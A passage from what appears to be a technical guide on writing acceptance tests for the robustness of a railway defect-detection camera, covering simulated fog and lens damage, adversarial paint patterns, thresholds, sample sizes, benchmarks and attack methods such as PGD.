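Fog and paint call for different ways of using the set. For fog, the tester can draw a visibility at random for each photograph and measure the average result. For paint, the tester needs the worst case, and the matching measure is robust accuracy, the share of test cases still answered correctly after the strongest attack tried on each:

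robust accuracy = (photographs on which every attack tried failed) ÷ (all photographs tested)

Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples can give a good estimate of an average, but the true worst case is usually impossible to compute. There are too many possible patterns to try. A tester may miss one that makes the system fail, so, apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but never lower.

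Most research on adversarial inputs uses a different perturbation set. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small limit, usually written ε. This set is easy to define and lets researchers compare results, but it is a poor description of what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change when measured pixel by pixel.

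### Tiny computed changes in an acceptance test

Researchers disagree about whether buyers should care about these tiny changes. They dispute both whether real attackers need to keep their changes tiny and whether attackers compute them. Only the objection about size counts against the usual research test.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. These methods work in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Attackers can also leave the input unchanged and wait for the system to make an ordinary mistake. A rail camera that finds 95% of defects misses one bad repair in twenty, even if the contractor does nothing to hide it.

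This last point also counts against some defences, because many of them make a model slightly worse on clean data. Suppose that a defence lowers the rail camera's detection rate on clean data by one percentage point, and that contractors tamper with one defect in a thousand. In every thousand defects, the operator would miss about ten more and protect at most one from tampering. The defence could still be worthwhile if a hidden bad repair were far more dangerous than an ordinary crack, but the operator would have to show that. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

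They also checked whether resistance to tiny changes carries over to larger ones. They tested the best defence then known for a standard collection of handwritten digits by altering only the background, leaving each digit legible. The defended model withstood none of these attacks. Drawing random lines across the images also produced errors, after a median of six attempts.

The evidence on actual attackers supports their argument. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), in slides for a talk on their paper, report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or from gradients, the calculations that show how much each part of an input affects a model's score. They then examined web pages on which a security company's phishing detector had given uncertain results. According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary, 100 of the pages were adversarial,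 and their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. This doesn't prove that nobody computes attacks, since a successful one might never reach a database. The answer given in the slides to the question in the title is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A more recent paper on software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), agrees that gradient attacks are impractical in that field. Intruders cannot see the deployed model's gradients, and the systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The paper considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model. A tester of the rail camera should therefore try mud, grease and random strokes of paint before more sophisticated attacks.

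Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, defend tests that make tiny changes to inputs, but admit that such tests are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. A system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although resisting tiny changes does not guarantee that it will resist realistic ones. Carlini and colleagues also consider these tests useful when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly. In a dissenting passage of the 2018 paper, Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

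The best evidence that computation can help attackers comes from Gmail, which uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the model with all its parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change. By changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases, so a malicious file could go to the wrong scanner. This was easier than disguising malware from a good scanner, which is laborious. After they improved the model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google put the new version into service.

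Yet the Gmail study doesn't show that changes have to be tiny. Nasr and colleagues note that nobody inspects the bytes of a malicious file by eye, so an attacker could change a thousand of them. They count bytes mainly to measure how difficult the attack is and to compare defences. They also acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a deployed system.

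Research on traffic sign recognition suggests testing the whole product as well as the model inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected, possibly because many commercial systems store the positions of signs they have detected. If a rail camera photographs each crack from several positions, the product might also recover from a single wrong answer by the model.

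It would be sensible for the operator to let the tester compute attacks, but only ones that a contractor could paint. If the supplier built its model on a public one, a contractor could do similar calculations at home, and 48.1% of respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey said they adapt models from third parties. Tiny changes to individual pixels should not decide acceptance, because somebody able to edit the image files could replace a photograph of a cracked rail with one of a sound rail. A pass mark for resisting such changes might also exclude every bidder, since even this simplified problem remains "largely unsolved", according to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

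The test is still worth running and reporting, because a very poor result may reveal a fragile model. ISO/IEC's draft includes it and measures adversarial robustness as the rate of wrong answers under a fixed maximum change, but does not specify that maximum. A buyer should set a threshold for the test if an attacker can make small digital changes to the input and has a reason to hide them.

### Three kinds of threshold

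An acceptance threshold is the result, fixed before the test, that separates a pass from a fail. The draft standard describes three ways to set one.

The first is the performance drop. The tester measures the system under normal and disturbed conditions with the same metric and subtracts. If the camera finds 95% of defects in clean photographs and 92% in fog, the drop is three percentage points, and the camera passes if the limit is five. This method favors systems that already perform poorly under normal conditions. A camera that finds 60% in clean photographs and 59% in fog has a drop of only one point. The operator should set a minimum for the result in fog as well, or use the minimum alone.

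A limit on the failure rate applies to tests in which each case either passes or fails. For example, the tester might add fog to a photograph and check whether the system's answer changes. This kind of test doesn't always need labels, because the tester can compare the system's two answers, so it is easy to run on thousands of photographs. But a system that calls everything "sound" never changes its answer and would score perfectly, so for the rail camera, a failure should mean a missed defect.

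The draft's third threshold is a critical probability, meant for failures so rare that ordinary testing may never produce one. The tester describes how the disturbances vary, uses simulation to estimate the probability that they cause a failure, and compares the estimate with a limit set beforehand. One technique, multilevel splitting, estimates this probability in stages. Suppose that one simulated disturbance in ten brings the "defect" score below a first level, one in ten of those brings it below a second, and so on through six levels, the last of which is the cut-off. The estimated probability of a miss is then 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, and the tester needs only thousands of simulations instead of many millions. The estimate depends on the assumed disturbances, so a simulation in which thick fog is too rare will make failure look too rare as well. The draft acknowledges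 that such methods give no guarantee, though they can uncover actual examples of failure.

The draft recommends two other measures for comparing models, but not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". Separability metrics estimate the smallest change that could alter a decision. If a photograph's score is 0.3 above the cut-off and can fall by at most 0.1 for each unit of change to the picture, it would take at least three units to alter the decision. However, the tester estimates that maximum rate from samples and may miss a steeper fall. Curvature analysis measures how sharply the surface formed by a model's outputs bends, on the theory that more robust models have simpler surfaces.

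The draft barely explains this restriction, saying only that the curvature method is comparative. In practice, neither number can be converted into a rate of missed defects. An operator can decide to tolerate missing one crack in ten in fog, but it has no basis for accepting a curvature of 0.4. The measures might help to choose between two bidders' cameras that perform equally well.

For methods that support a pass or fail decision, the draft requires a threshold before the assessment. However, if nobody sets one when the project begins, the draft lets developers set it during development, after measuring baseline performance. A supplier could then choose a figure that its model already meets. The operator should therefore write the threshold into the invitation to tender. It should also set a threshold for each important part of the domain, such as night-time photographs, so that good results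 by day cannot make up for bad ones at night.

### How many photographs

The draft standard sets no minimum sample size or confidence level, so the contract must set both. Otherwise, a supplier could test ten foggy photographs, find the defect in nine and claim a 90% detection rate.

The calculation is simplest when the requirement allows no failures during the test. If a system fails 1% of the time, its probability of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the test permits one failure to allow for bad luck, it needs 473 trials to show a rate below 1%.

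This test suits the requirement that the camera detect when its view is blocked, because staff can easily cover the lens 299 times. But the trials must be independent, and 299 photographs of the same cloth on the same afternoon amount to little more than one trial. The testers should vary the material, the light, and how much of the lens they cover.

Where some failures are acceptable, the tester needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose that the operator requires the system to find 90% of defects in fog, and that it finds 92% of those in the test. A common approximation for the one-sided lower bound at 95% confidence is

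*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the share found and *n* is the number of photographs. With 3,000 photographs the bound is about 91.2%, so the system passes. With 300 it is about 89.4%, so the same score of 92% does not demonstrate 90%. An exact calculation gives about 91.1% and 88.9% and leads to the same decisions.

A count is easier to put in the contract than a formula. By the exact method, the system must find at least 2,728 of 3,000 defects, or 279 of 300 in a smaller test. Either count keeps the risk of accepting a system that finds less than 90% of defects to at most 5%. However, the larger test is much less likely to reject a good system. A system with a true detection rate of 92% would pass the test with 3,000 photographs about 98% of the time, but would pass the test with 300 only about 30% of the time.

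These figures assume that every photograph shows a different defect. If the 3,000 photographs showed only 300 defects, ten times each, and the system usually either found a defect in all ten or missed it in all ten, the test would be hardly more informative than one with 300 photographs.

The target for clean photographs, 2,850 out of 3,000, contains no such margin. A system that just reaches it has demonstrated a success rate of about 94.3% at 95% confidence. To demonstrate a 95% success rate at that confidence, it would have to find 2,870. Either count is defensible, but the contract should specify which one the operator wants.

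All of these calculations assume a single attempt. A system whose true rate in fog is exactly 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing one attempt, but with three attempts on fresh photographs, its chance of passing at least one rises to as much as 14%. If the attempts reuse the same photographs, the supplier can also learn from its failures what the test set contains.

### What the interval leaves out, and the attack budget

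A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which defects were photographed. The tester calculates it by treating the 3,000 photographed defects as a random sample of the defects on the line. Testers do not choose attacks at random from all possible attacks, so the interval does not account for attacks they did not try.

Suppose a tester tries one painted pattern and the system still finds 92% of the defects. The lower bound of 91.2% applies only to that pattern. Another pattern might reduce detection to 20%, and testing the first on 30,000 photographs would not reveal this. In practice, later researchers using better attacks have found proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors had reported, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 such defences.

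The contract cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can require a thorough search for failures. An attack budget sets the number of queries and the amount of computing and staff time for that search. It should be a minimum as well as a maximum, because a tester who stops after an hour may miss failures and report the system as more robust than it is. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries when the attacker sees only the system's answers, so 1,000 queries per photograph is a reasonable starting point.

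The number of queries alone is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, with both relying on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the winners' attack may well have taken more time.

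### The complete clause

The operator can now replace "the system shall be robust" with a clause like the one below. The limits on visibility, speed, paint and false alarms, the threshold for painted patterns, and the attack budget are examples, and a real operator would have to justify its own.

1. The system shall meet this clause on the operator's main lines, at train speeds of up to 100 km/h, by day and under the train's own lamps, in dry weather, in rain, and in fog with visibility of at least 100 metres.
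2. The supplier shall fix the model and its cut-off score before the first test and use them unchanged in every test. The assessor shall use the operator's 3,000 held-back photographs, each showing a different defect, and 3,000 photographs of sound rail.
3. In clean photographs, the system shall mark at least 2,850 of the 3,000 defects as "defect".
4. The assessor shall add fog to each photograph by the method in the annex, with a visibility drawn at random between 100 and 500 metres. The system shall then find at least 2,728 of the 3,000 defects, which demonstrates a rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence.
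5. Both in clean photographs and in fog, the system shall mark no more than 20 of the 3,000 photographs of sound rail as "defect", which demonstrates a false-alarm rate below 1% at 95% confidence.
6. The assessor shall obscure the lens in 299 independent trials, varying the material, the light and the area covered. The system shall report the photograph as unusable in every trial.
7. The assessor shall act as a repair contractor who wants the system to mark a defect as "sound". In each photograph of a defect, the assessor may add a painted pattern to up to 10% of the visible rail surface without covering the defect, and an inspector must confirm that the defect is still visible. After the strongest attack tried on each photograph, the system shall find at least 2,437 of the 3,000 defects, which demonstrates robust accuracy of at least 80% against those attacks at 95% confidence.
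8. For paragraph 7, the supplier shall give the assessor full access to the model. The assessor shall use 1,000 queries per photograph, 200 hours on one graphics processor and 20 working days of staff time, and shall try both simple and computed patterns. The assessor may stop work on a photograph once an attack on it succeeds.
9. The assessor shall also report robust accuracy against changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. This result shall not affect acceptance.
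10. The system fails if it misses any threshold in paragraphs 3 to 7. The supplier has one attempt, and any further attempt requires new held-back photographs.

The annex matters as much as the clause, since a weak fog simulation would make paragraph 4 easy to pass. The false-alarm limit may also be too generous. If one photograph in a thousand shows a defect, a 1% false-alarm rate would give inspectors about ten false alarms for every real defect. Poisoned training data, such as the subcontractor's pictures with the yellow mark, needs a separate clause.

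A supplier may refuse to promise 80% against painted patterns. The operator is better off learning this before it signs the contract, when it can still lower the figure and send inspectors on foot to every newly repaired section of track.

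## Testing with accidentally corrupted inputs

The simplest way to test the rail camera against fog is to add artificial fog to a clear photograph of a known defect and see whether the system still finds the defect. The label stays correct, and the tester can repeat the test with thousands of photographs and many kinds of corruption. The result is useful only if the artificial corruption resembles what will affect the camera's images in service, so most of the work is choosing the types of corruption and checking that they are realistic.

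### Choosing the damage and its severity

An engineer can derive a list of corruptions from the operating domain by tracing the image's path from the rail to the model and noting what could go wrong along the way. Fog and rain come between the rail and the lens, and dirt collects on the lens. The camera adds motion blur and noise, and compression or a bad connection can then damage the stored picture. A tester who combines several of these corruptions should apply them in the same order. Adding noise before blur makes the test too easy, because the blur smooths away noise that a real camera would have left in the picture.

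Severity should be given in physical units wherever possible, because a railway engineer can't interpret "blur level 3". A train travelling at 100 km/h moves about 2.8 millimetres during a 0.1-millisecond exposure. If each pixel covers half a millimetre of rail, every point on the rail smears across nearly six pixels. The operator can calculate the worst blur in its operating domain from the train's top speed and the camera's settings.

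Fog takes a little more care. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance over which fog weakens a beam of light to 5% of its strength, so the share of light that crosses a distance *d* unscattered is

0.05^(*d* ÷ *V*).

In the thickest fog in the operator's clause, where visibility is 100 metres, a camera one metre above the rail still receives 97% of the light, while a camera looking at rail 20 metres ahead receives 55%. The annex that describes the fog simulation therefore has to state the distance between camera and rail. Otherwise the supplier could choose a distance at which the fog makes almost no difference. The annex should also cover glare from the train's own lamps.

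Testing with more severe damage is useful only up to a limit. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of steering image models, left out the strongest of five standard damage levels because it often hid the object. For the rail camera, as with painted patterns, the limit is the point where an inspector can no longer see the defect.

Corruption added to video must also be consistent between frames. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models reason about damaged video, moves raindrops and snowflakes along continuous paths but keeps the droplets on a wet lens in the same place. If the rail camera photographs each crack several times, a raindrop may spoil one picture, but a smear on the lens could spoil the same part of every picture.

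### Sound, sensor readings and tables

The same approach works for other kinds of data. For sound, testers can state in decibels how much stronger the speech is than the background noise. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels their power is equal.

Sensor readings can stop, drift, arrive late or freeze at the last value. A frozen reading may be the hardest to notice, because each value looks normal. Suppose the inspection train uses a wheel sensor to record where it took each photograph. If the sensor drifts by 0.1%, the recorded position is off by 10 metres after 10 kilometres, and an inspector may look at the wrong piece of rail even though the model found the crack. Testers should add such faults to the raw data where they can. *GRAPE-Bench* does this for transmission errors by altering the encoded video instead of drawing blocks on the finished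 pictures.

ISO/IEC's draft standard on robustness testing mentions sensor degradation and missing data but has no procedure for simulating either. With tables, the important choice is which values to delete. Suppose a system predicts rail breaks from each rail's age, traffic and past repairs. Deleting 10% of the ages at random is an easy test. In real records, whole depots may have failed to enter ages, or ages may be missing mainly for the oldest rails, which were laid before records were digital. In the latter case, software that fills each gap with the average age would treat the oldest rails as if they were of average age. The tester should try all three patterns, because a system that handles random gaps may fail on the others.

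### Comparing clean and damaged pairs

The tester should run both the clean and the damaged version of every photograph. ISO/IEC's draft calls two inputs that differ only in the damage a "minimal pair". Suppose the camera finds 2,850 of the 3,000 defects in the clean photographs and 2,760 in the foggy versions. The net loss is 90, but comparing the pairs might show that in fog the camera missed 150 defects it had found in the clean photographs and found 60 it had missed. An engineer can then check whether, for example, most of the 150 are hairline cracks.

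Pairs also make the estimate more precise. If *b* is the number of defects lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the drop is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

In the example, the drop is 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 0.9 points either way. With two separate sets of 3,000 photographs, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

After measuring each kind of damage separately, the tester can use the results as a baseline for combinations. Suppose the camera finds 95% of defects in clean photographs, 92% in fog and 70% with a dirty lens. If each kind of damage removed the same share of detections with or without the other, the camera would find about 68% with both (0.92 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95). A measured result of 40% would mean that fog and dirt each do more harm when the other is present, and that the separate tests had made the camera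 seem safer than it was.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

Most image tests of this kind derive from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this test set, which applies 15 types of corruption to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. The types are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 corrupted versions.

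To combine the results, they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For damage type *c* and severity *s*, with *E* as the error rate,

corruption error = (sum of the model's *E* over the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's *E* over the same five).

If a model's error rates at the five severity levels of one corruption type are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, the model's corruption error for that type is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 types. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7%.

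Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures. Suppose the model in the example gets 10% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 30%. Both sums then fall to 150, so the relative error is 100%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes at every severity, but it loses as much accuracy to damage as AlexNet does. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that most of the improvement on damaged pictures from AlexNet to ResNet came from being better on all pictures.

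Neither figure suits an acceptance test, because a buyer cannot convert a ratio to AlexNet's errors into a number of missed cracks, and the five damage levels have no physical units. The list of damage types is still a useful reminder of what to consider.

More recent benchmarks suggest that damage that looks worse is not necessarily harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about pictures. All have downloadable weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models were not included. The tests used 42 kinds of damage at three levels each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, making 133 settings. On a set of general questions about pictures, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85% and 91% correctly when the pictures were clean. Severe darkening lowered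 their accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The mildest level of "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points and was sometimes more harmful than the stronger levels.

Resampling or warping the picture caused the largest losses, of up to 34 points. This matters to the railway because software often resamples pictures when it resizes them for a model. If the operator fits a camera with a different resolution, the resizing could do more harm than the weather. The tests should therefore include resizing and compression, and cover mild as well as severe damage.

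Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without the pictures. On a second, professional-level set of questions, the average score fell by only 11.9 points, so damaging the pictures could not show much on that set. One small model did slightly better with damaged pictures than with clean ones. A tester could run a similar check on the rail camera by editing the crack out of some photographs. If the system still reports a defect, it may have learned to recognise the chalk marks that inspectors leave beside cracks.

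A supplier that builds on a public model may inherit its weaknesses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Meta with nine types of everyday edit, such as compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits also reduced the accuracy of applications built on them. The bidder with the highest accuracy on clean inputs may not have the most robust system. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

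### Checking simulated damage against the real thing

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how well models labelled each part of a scene, such as road or pavement, in artificially damaged pictures and in street scenes photographed in bad weather or at night. Averaged over all types of artificial damage, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for brightness, which was meant to represent night-time. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

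The paper concludes that simulated damage is a reliable substitute for real damage when comparing models overall, though not for every type of damage. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern but goes further, concluding that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather. That may be reasonable for ranking many models by their average scores, but it is poor advice for an operator with a pass mark for fog, since fog is one of the two conditions in which the substitute worked worst. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the same models do well in both tests, and all of them could still miss twice as many objects in real fog as in simulated fog.

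Making the simulation look realistic is a useful first step. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measured properties of photographs taken in real rain and snow, and required each level of simulated weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those values. It acknowledges that this checks only appearance, not whether models would rank in the same order in real weather as in simulated weather.

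The operator should therefore compare detection rates too. Its staff could photograph 300 known defects on foggy mornings, before anyone repairs them. If the camera finds 92% of defects in simulated fog and 80% in real fog, the sampling margin on the second figure is about 4.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Either the simulation is too easy or the real photographs differ in some other way, and the operator should not accept the 92% figure until it knows which. To test a dirty lens, staff can smear real grease and brake dust on the glass instead of simulating them.

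### Three experiments from aviation

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes tests with accidentally corrupted inputs on three aviation systems. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, known as MLEAP, and the views in the report are theirs and not necessarily the agency's. None of the systems was under consideration for approval.

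The first system transcribes radio calls between pilots and air traffic controllers. The target was a word error rate of 10%, regardless of noise, accent or speed of speech. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The team shortened 3,595 recordings in steps of 5%, up to 45%, at which point speech is about 1.8 times as fast. Two speech recognisers, KALDI and Wav2Vec, stayed fairly accurate until the recordings were a quarter shorter. Beyond that, both became less accurate, and KALDI declined faster.

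The team could not generate accents from existing recordings, so it used recordings of speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents. At the original speed, KALDI's average error rates were 91%, 88% and 90%, roughly nine times the target. Speeding up the German-accented speech raised the rate to about 97%. The system would have met a ten-point limit on the drop in performance, although it got nearly every word wrong. The experiment also left out background noise, which the target covers.

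The second system looks for damage in photographs of aircraft. *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, sets the target at 95% accuracy. The full report gives the target as 95% in one place, 80% in another, and the accuracy of a human inspector in a third. The team tested a version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 522 photographs with ten levels each of blur, motion blur, noise and extra brightness. They measured average precision, which reflects both missed dents and false alarms, so the results are not directly comparable with any of the targets.

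On clean photographs, average precision was 54% for dents visible in ordinary light and 69% for dents visible only under a lamp. Ordinary blur ruined detection of the dents visible in ordinary light at most levels, while precision for the lamp-only dents fell sharply and then levelled off at around 30%. Detection of both kinds failed under motion blur or extra brightness. The team suspected that an imbalance in the training data was the cause and suggested adding more varied examples.

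The motion blur may have been unreasonably strong. Each level added 10 pixels of movement, and a typical dent was 40 to 50 pixels wide. If both figures refer to the same image size, the blur at level 5 was as long as the dent. A model that fails at that level may be no worse than a person. The report doesn't relate the levels to any real camera, so an assessor couldn't tell from these results which failures would matter in a hangar.

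The third system, ACAS Xu, computes how a drone should turn to avoid other aircraft. The original version looks up its advice in 2 gigabytes of tables, which the learned version replaces with 45 small neural networks. The target was 100% agreement with the tables. The team did not test corrupted inputs. The system has only a few inputs, such as distance and speed, each with fixed limits, so the team used software that can prove properties for whole ranges of values. Seven of ten safety properties held, and the software found counterexamples to the other three.

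The report argues that special tests of rare inputs are unnecessary once a proof covers the full range. This is correct for rare but accurate inputs, but the proof doesn't protect against a faulty sensor. If another aircraft is 5,000 feet away and the sensor reports 8,000, both figures are within the range the proof covers, and a network that matches the tables perfectly will give the correct advice for an aircraft 8,000 feet away.

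### How an average hides a failure

Suppose the rail camera finds 92% of defects in fog, 93% with motion blur and 70% with a dirty lens. The average is 85%, which sounds acceptable but isn't close to any of the three results. With 3,000 defects in each test, the camera misses 240 in fog, 210 with motion blur and 900 with a dirty lens, so two thirds of all the misses come from the dirty lens. The average doesn't show that cleaning the lens more often might be the cheapest way to improve safety.

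A supplier can also raise an average without improving the product. If it adds three mild kinds of damage to the test, and the camera detects 95% of defects under each, the average rises from 85% to 90%, but the camera still misses 30% of defects when the lens is dirty. Including kinds of damage that are nearly the same can also distort the average. In *CrowdCC*, the tested cases ranked in almost the same order under lens flare as under haze, with a rank correlation of 0.944, even though flare arises in the lens and haze in the air. A test that included both would partly count the same strength or weakness twice.

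Weighting each result by how often the condition occurs gives a better estimate of the total number of missed defects, but it doesn't show how they cluster. A lens that gets dirty in the morning may stay dirty all day, and the camera would then miss nearly a third of the defects along one whole route.

*VLM-RobustBench* shows a similar pattern. One model, Molmo2-8B, lost no more than one point under about 90% of the mild kinds of damage, but 33.9 points in its worst setting. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst drop and the share of settings with severe failures alongside the averages. This gives the operator another reason to set a separate pass mark for each condition, as its clause does for fog.

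### Training on the test's own damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train models on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to say so clearly if they did. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types. A model can learn features specific to one fog-generating program, such as the texture of its clouds, and score well on that program's images without performing any better in real fog.

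The operator wants a camera that works in fog, so it can hardly forbid its supplier to train on foggy photographs, but it can test on types of damage that the training did not include. *BIRD* (2025), a study of how to pass robustness from one model to another, trained the first model on 15 types of damage and tested the second on four others. This is better than testing on the same 15, but the four included Gaussian blur and speckle noise, and the training had already covered several kinds of blur and noise. Good results on damage similar to that used in training are weak evidence of how a model will handle something unfamiliar, such as grease.

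The operator's contract requires the assessor to add fog "by the method in the annex", and the supplier can read the annex. If the annex contains the program that adds the fog, the supplier can use it to make unlimited training images with the same kind of fog as the test. The annex should instead set the range of visibility, the camera distance and the realism checks, and leave the program with the assessor. The foggy-morning photographs provide a second safeguard, as long as the supplier never sees them.

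### When a refusal counts as a pass

A system should flag images that are too degraded to judge, and a tester has to decide how to score those refusals. Suppose a camera system is tested on 3,000 foggy photographs of defects and marks 2,400 as "defect", 150 as "sound" and 450 as "unusable". It has found 80% of the defects, but the supplier could report 94% by leaving out the refusals, or 95% by counting them as correct. All three figures are arithmetically correct, so the contract has to specify how to calculate the rate.

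The right score for a refusal on a corrupted input depends on whether the operator bought the system to work with that kind of corruption. If the corruption falls within the operating domain, the refusal should count as a failure. Outside that domain, the operator wants a refusal, although a correct answer is also welcome.

| Photograph | Marked "defect" | Marked "sound" | Marked "unusable" |
|---|---|---|---|
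| Defect, within the operating domain | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Defect, in conditions outside the domain | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sound rail, within the operating domain | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lens blocked | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The third row fills a gap in the operator's clause, which limits how often the system may mark sound rail as "defect" but not how often it may refuse. A system that returned "unusable" whenever it would otherwise have returned "sound" could pass every test of defects, false alarms and blocked lenses, yet inspectors would still have to check almost the whole line. The operator could prevent this by allowing at most 20 refusals in the 3,000 photographs of sound rail, both clean and in fog.

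A system can safely refuse an input outside its domain only if someone or something else can take over in time. The ACAS Xu design has the drone switch back to the original tables when it detects a situation that the networks get wrong, because the drone needs new advice every second and cannot wait for a person. Keeping the tables on board uses some of the storage that the networks were meant to save. The railway has more time, but if the train reports 40 kilometres of unusable photographs on Friday evening and nobody inspects the line until Monday, trains will run over unchecked rail all weekend. The operator should set a deadline for the inspection, rehearse the handover with its own staff, and count a missed deadline as a failure even if the camera raised the alarm correctly.

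## Testing with adversarial inputs

To measure robust accuracy, the assessor must search for the pattern of paint that the camera handles worst. The result depends partly on the assessor's skill, and published tests show that even specialists have often stopped at attacks that were too weak.

### How an attack search works

A search needs a number that rises as the model comes closer to an error, which researchers call the loss. For the rail camera it could simply be the "defect" score with its sign reversed. If *x* is the original photograph, *y* the right answer, *f* the model and *S* the perturbation set for that photograph, the attacker's problem is to

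maximise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over every altered photograph *x*′ in *S*.

Nobody can try every picture in *S*, so most attacks climb towards a high loss in small steps. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a confusing name, since here the method goes uphill). The gradient ∇*L* shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. When no pixel may change by more than ε, one step is

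*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + α × sign(∇*L*)).

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of the change, and the projection *P* resets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose ε is 2 brightness levels and α is 1. A pixel started at 120 and is now at 121.5, and the gradient shows that brightening it would raise the loss. The step takes it to 122.5, and the projection brings it back to 122. The program does this to every pixel at once, runs the model on the new picture, and repeats, often for 100 steps or more. It may then start again from another random point, because a search can get stuck.

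Painted patterns need a different projection, one that restores every pixel outside the painted area and replaces any colour that paint cannot produce with the nearest colour that it can. The assessor also has to try several positions for the paint.

### What access each attack needs

PGD is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's design and parameters. Black-box attackers must submit altered pictures and keep the changes that help. They learn less from each query if they see only "defect" or "sound" instead of the model's scores. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that attacks that use only the final answer can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. The contractor in the operator's threat model gets only one answer per repair, so collecting thousands would take years.

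An attacker can also compute a pattern on a different model and try it on the real one. Such a transferred attack needs no queries, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore cannot disprove a claim that a system has a robust accuracy of, say, 40%. Success depends on how similar the two models are, and separately trained models of the same design may differ a great deal.

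A supplier that adapts a public model makes its own model easier to attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, lists one defended model with 71.28% accuracy under the standard attacks. Attacks transferred from the public model it was built on reduced this to 64.20%. The assessor should therefore ask which model the supplier started from, and also test the supplier's model with attacks developed on that one.

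In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene instead of the image file, for example with a printed patch or a painted rail. The pattern has to work at whatever distance, angle and light the camera meets. To find one, the attacker can simulate many such conditions and average the gradients:

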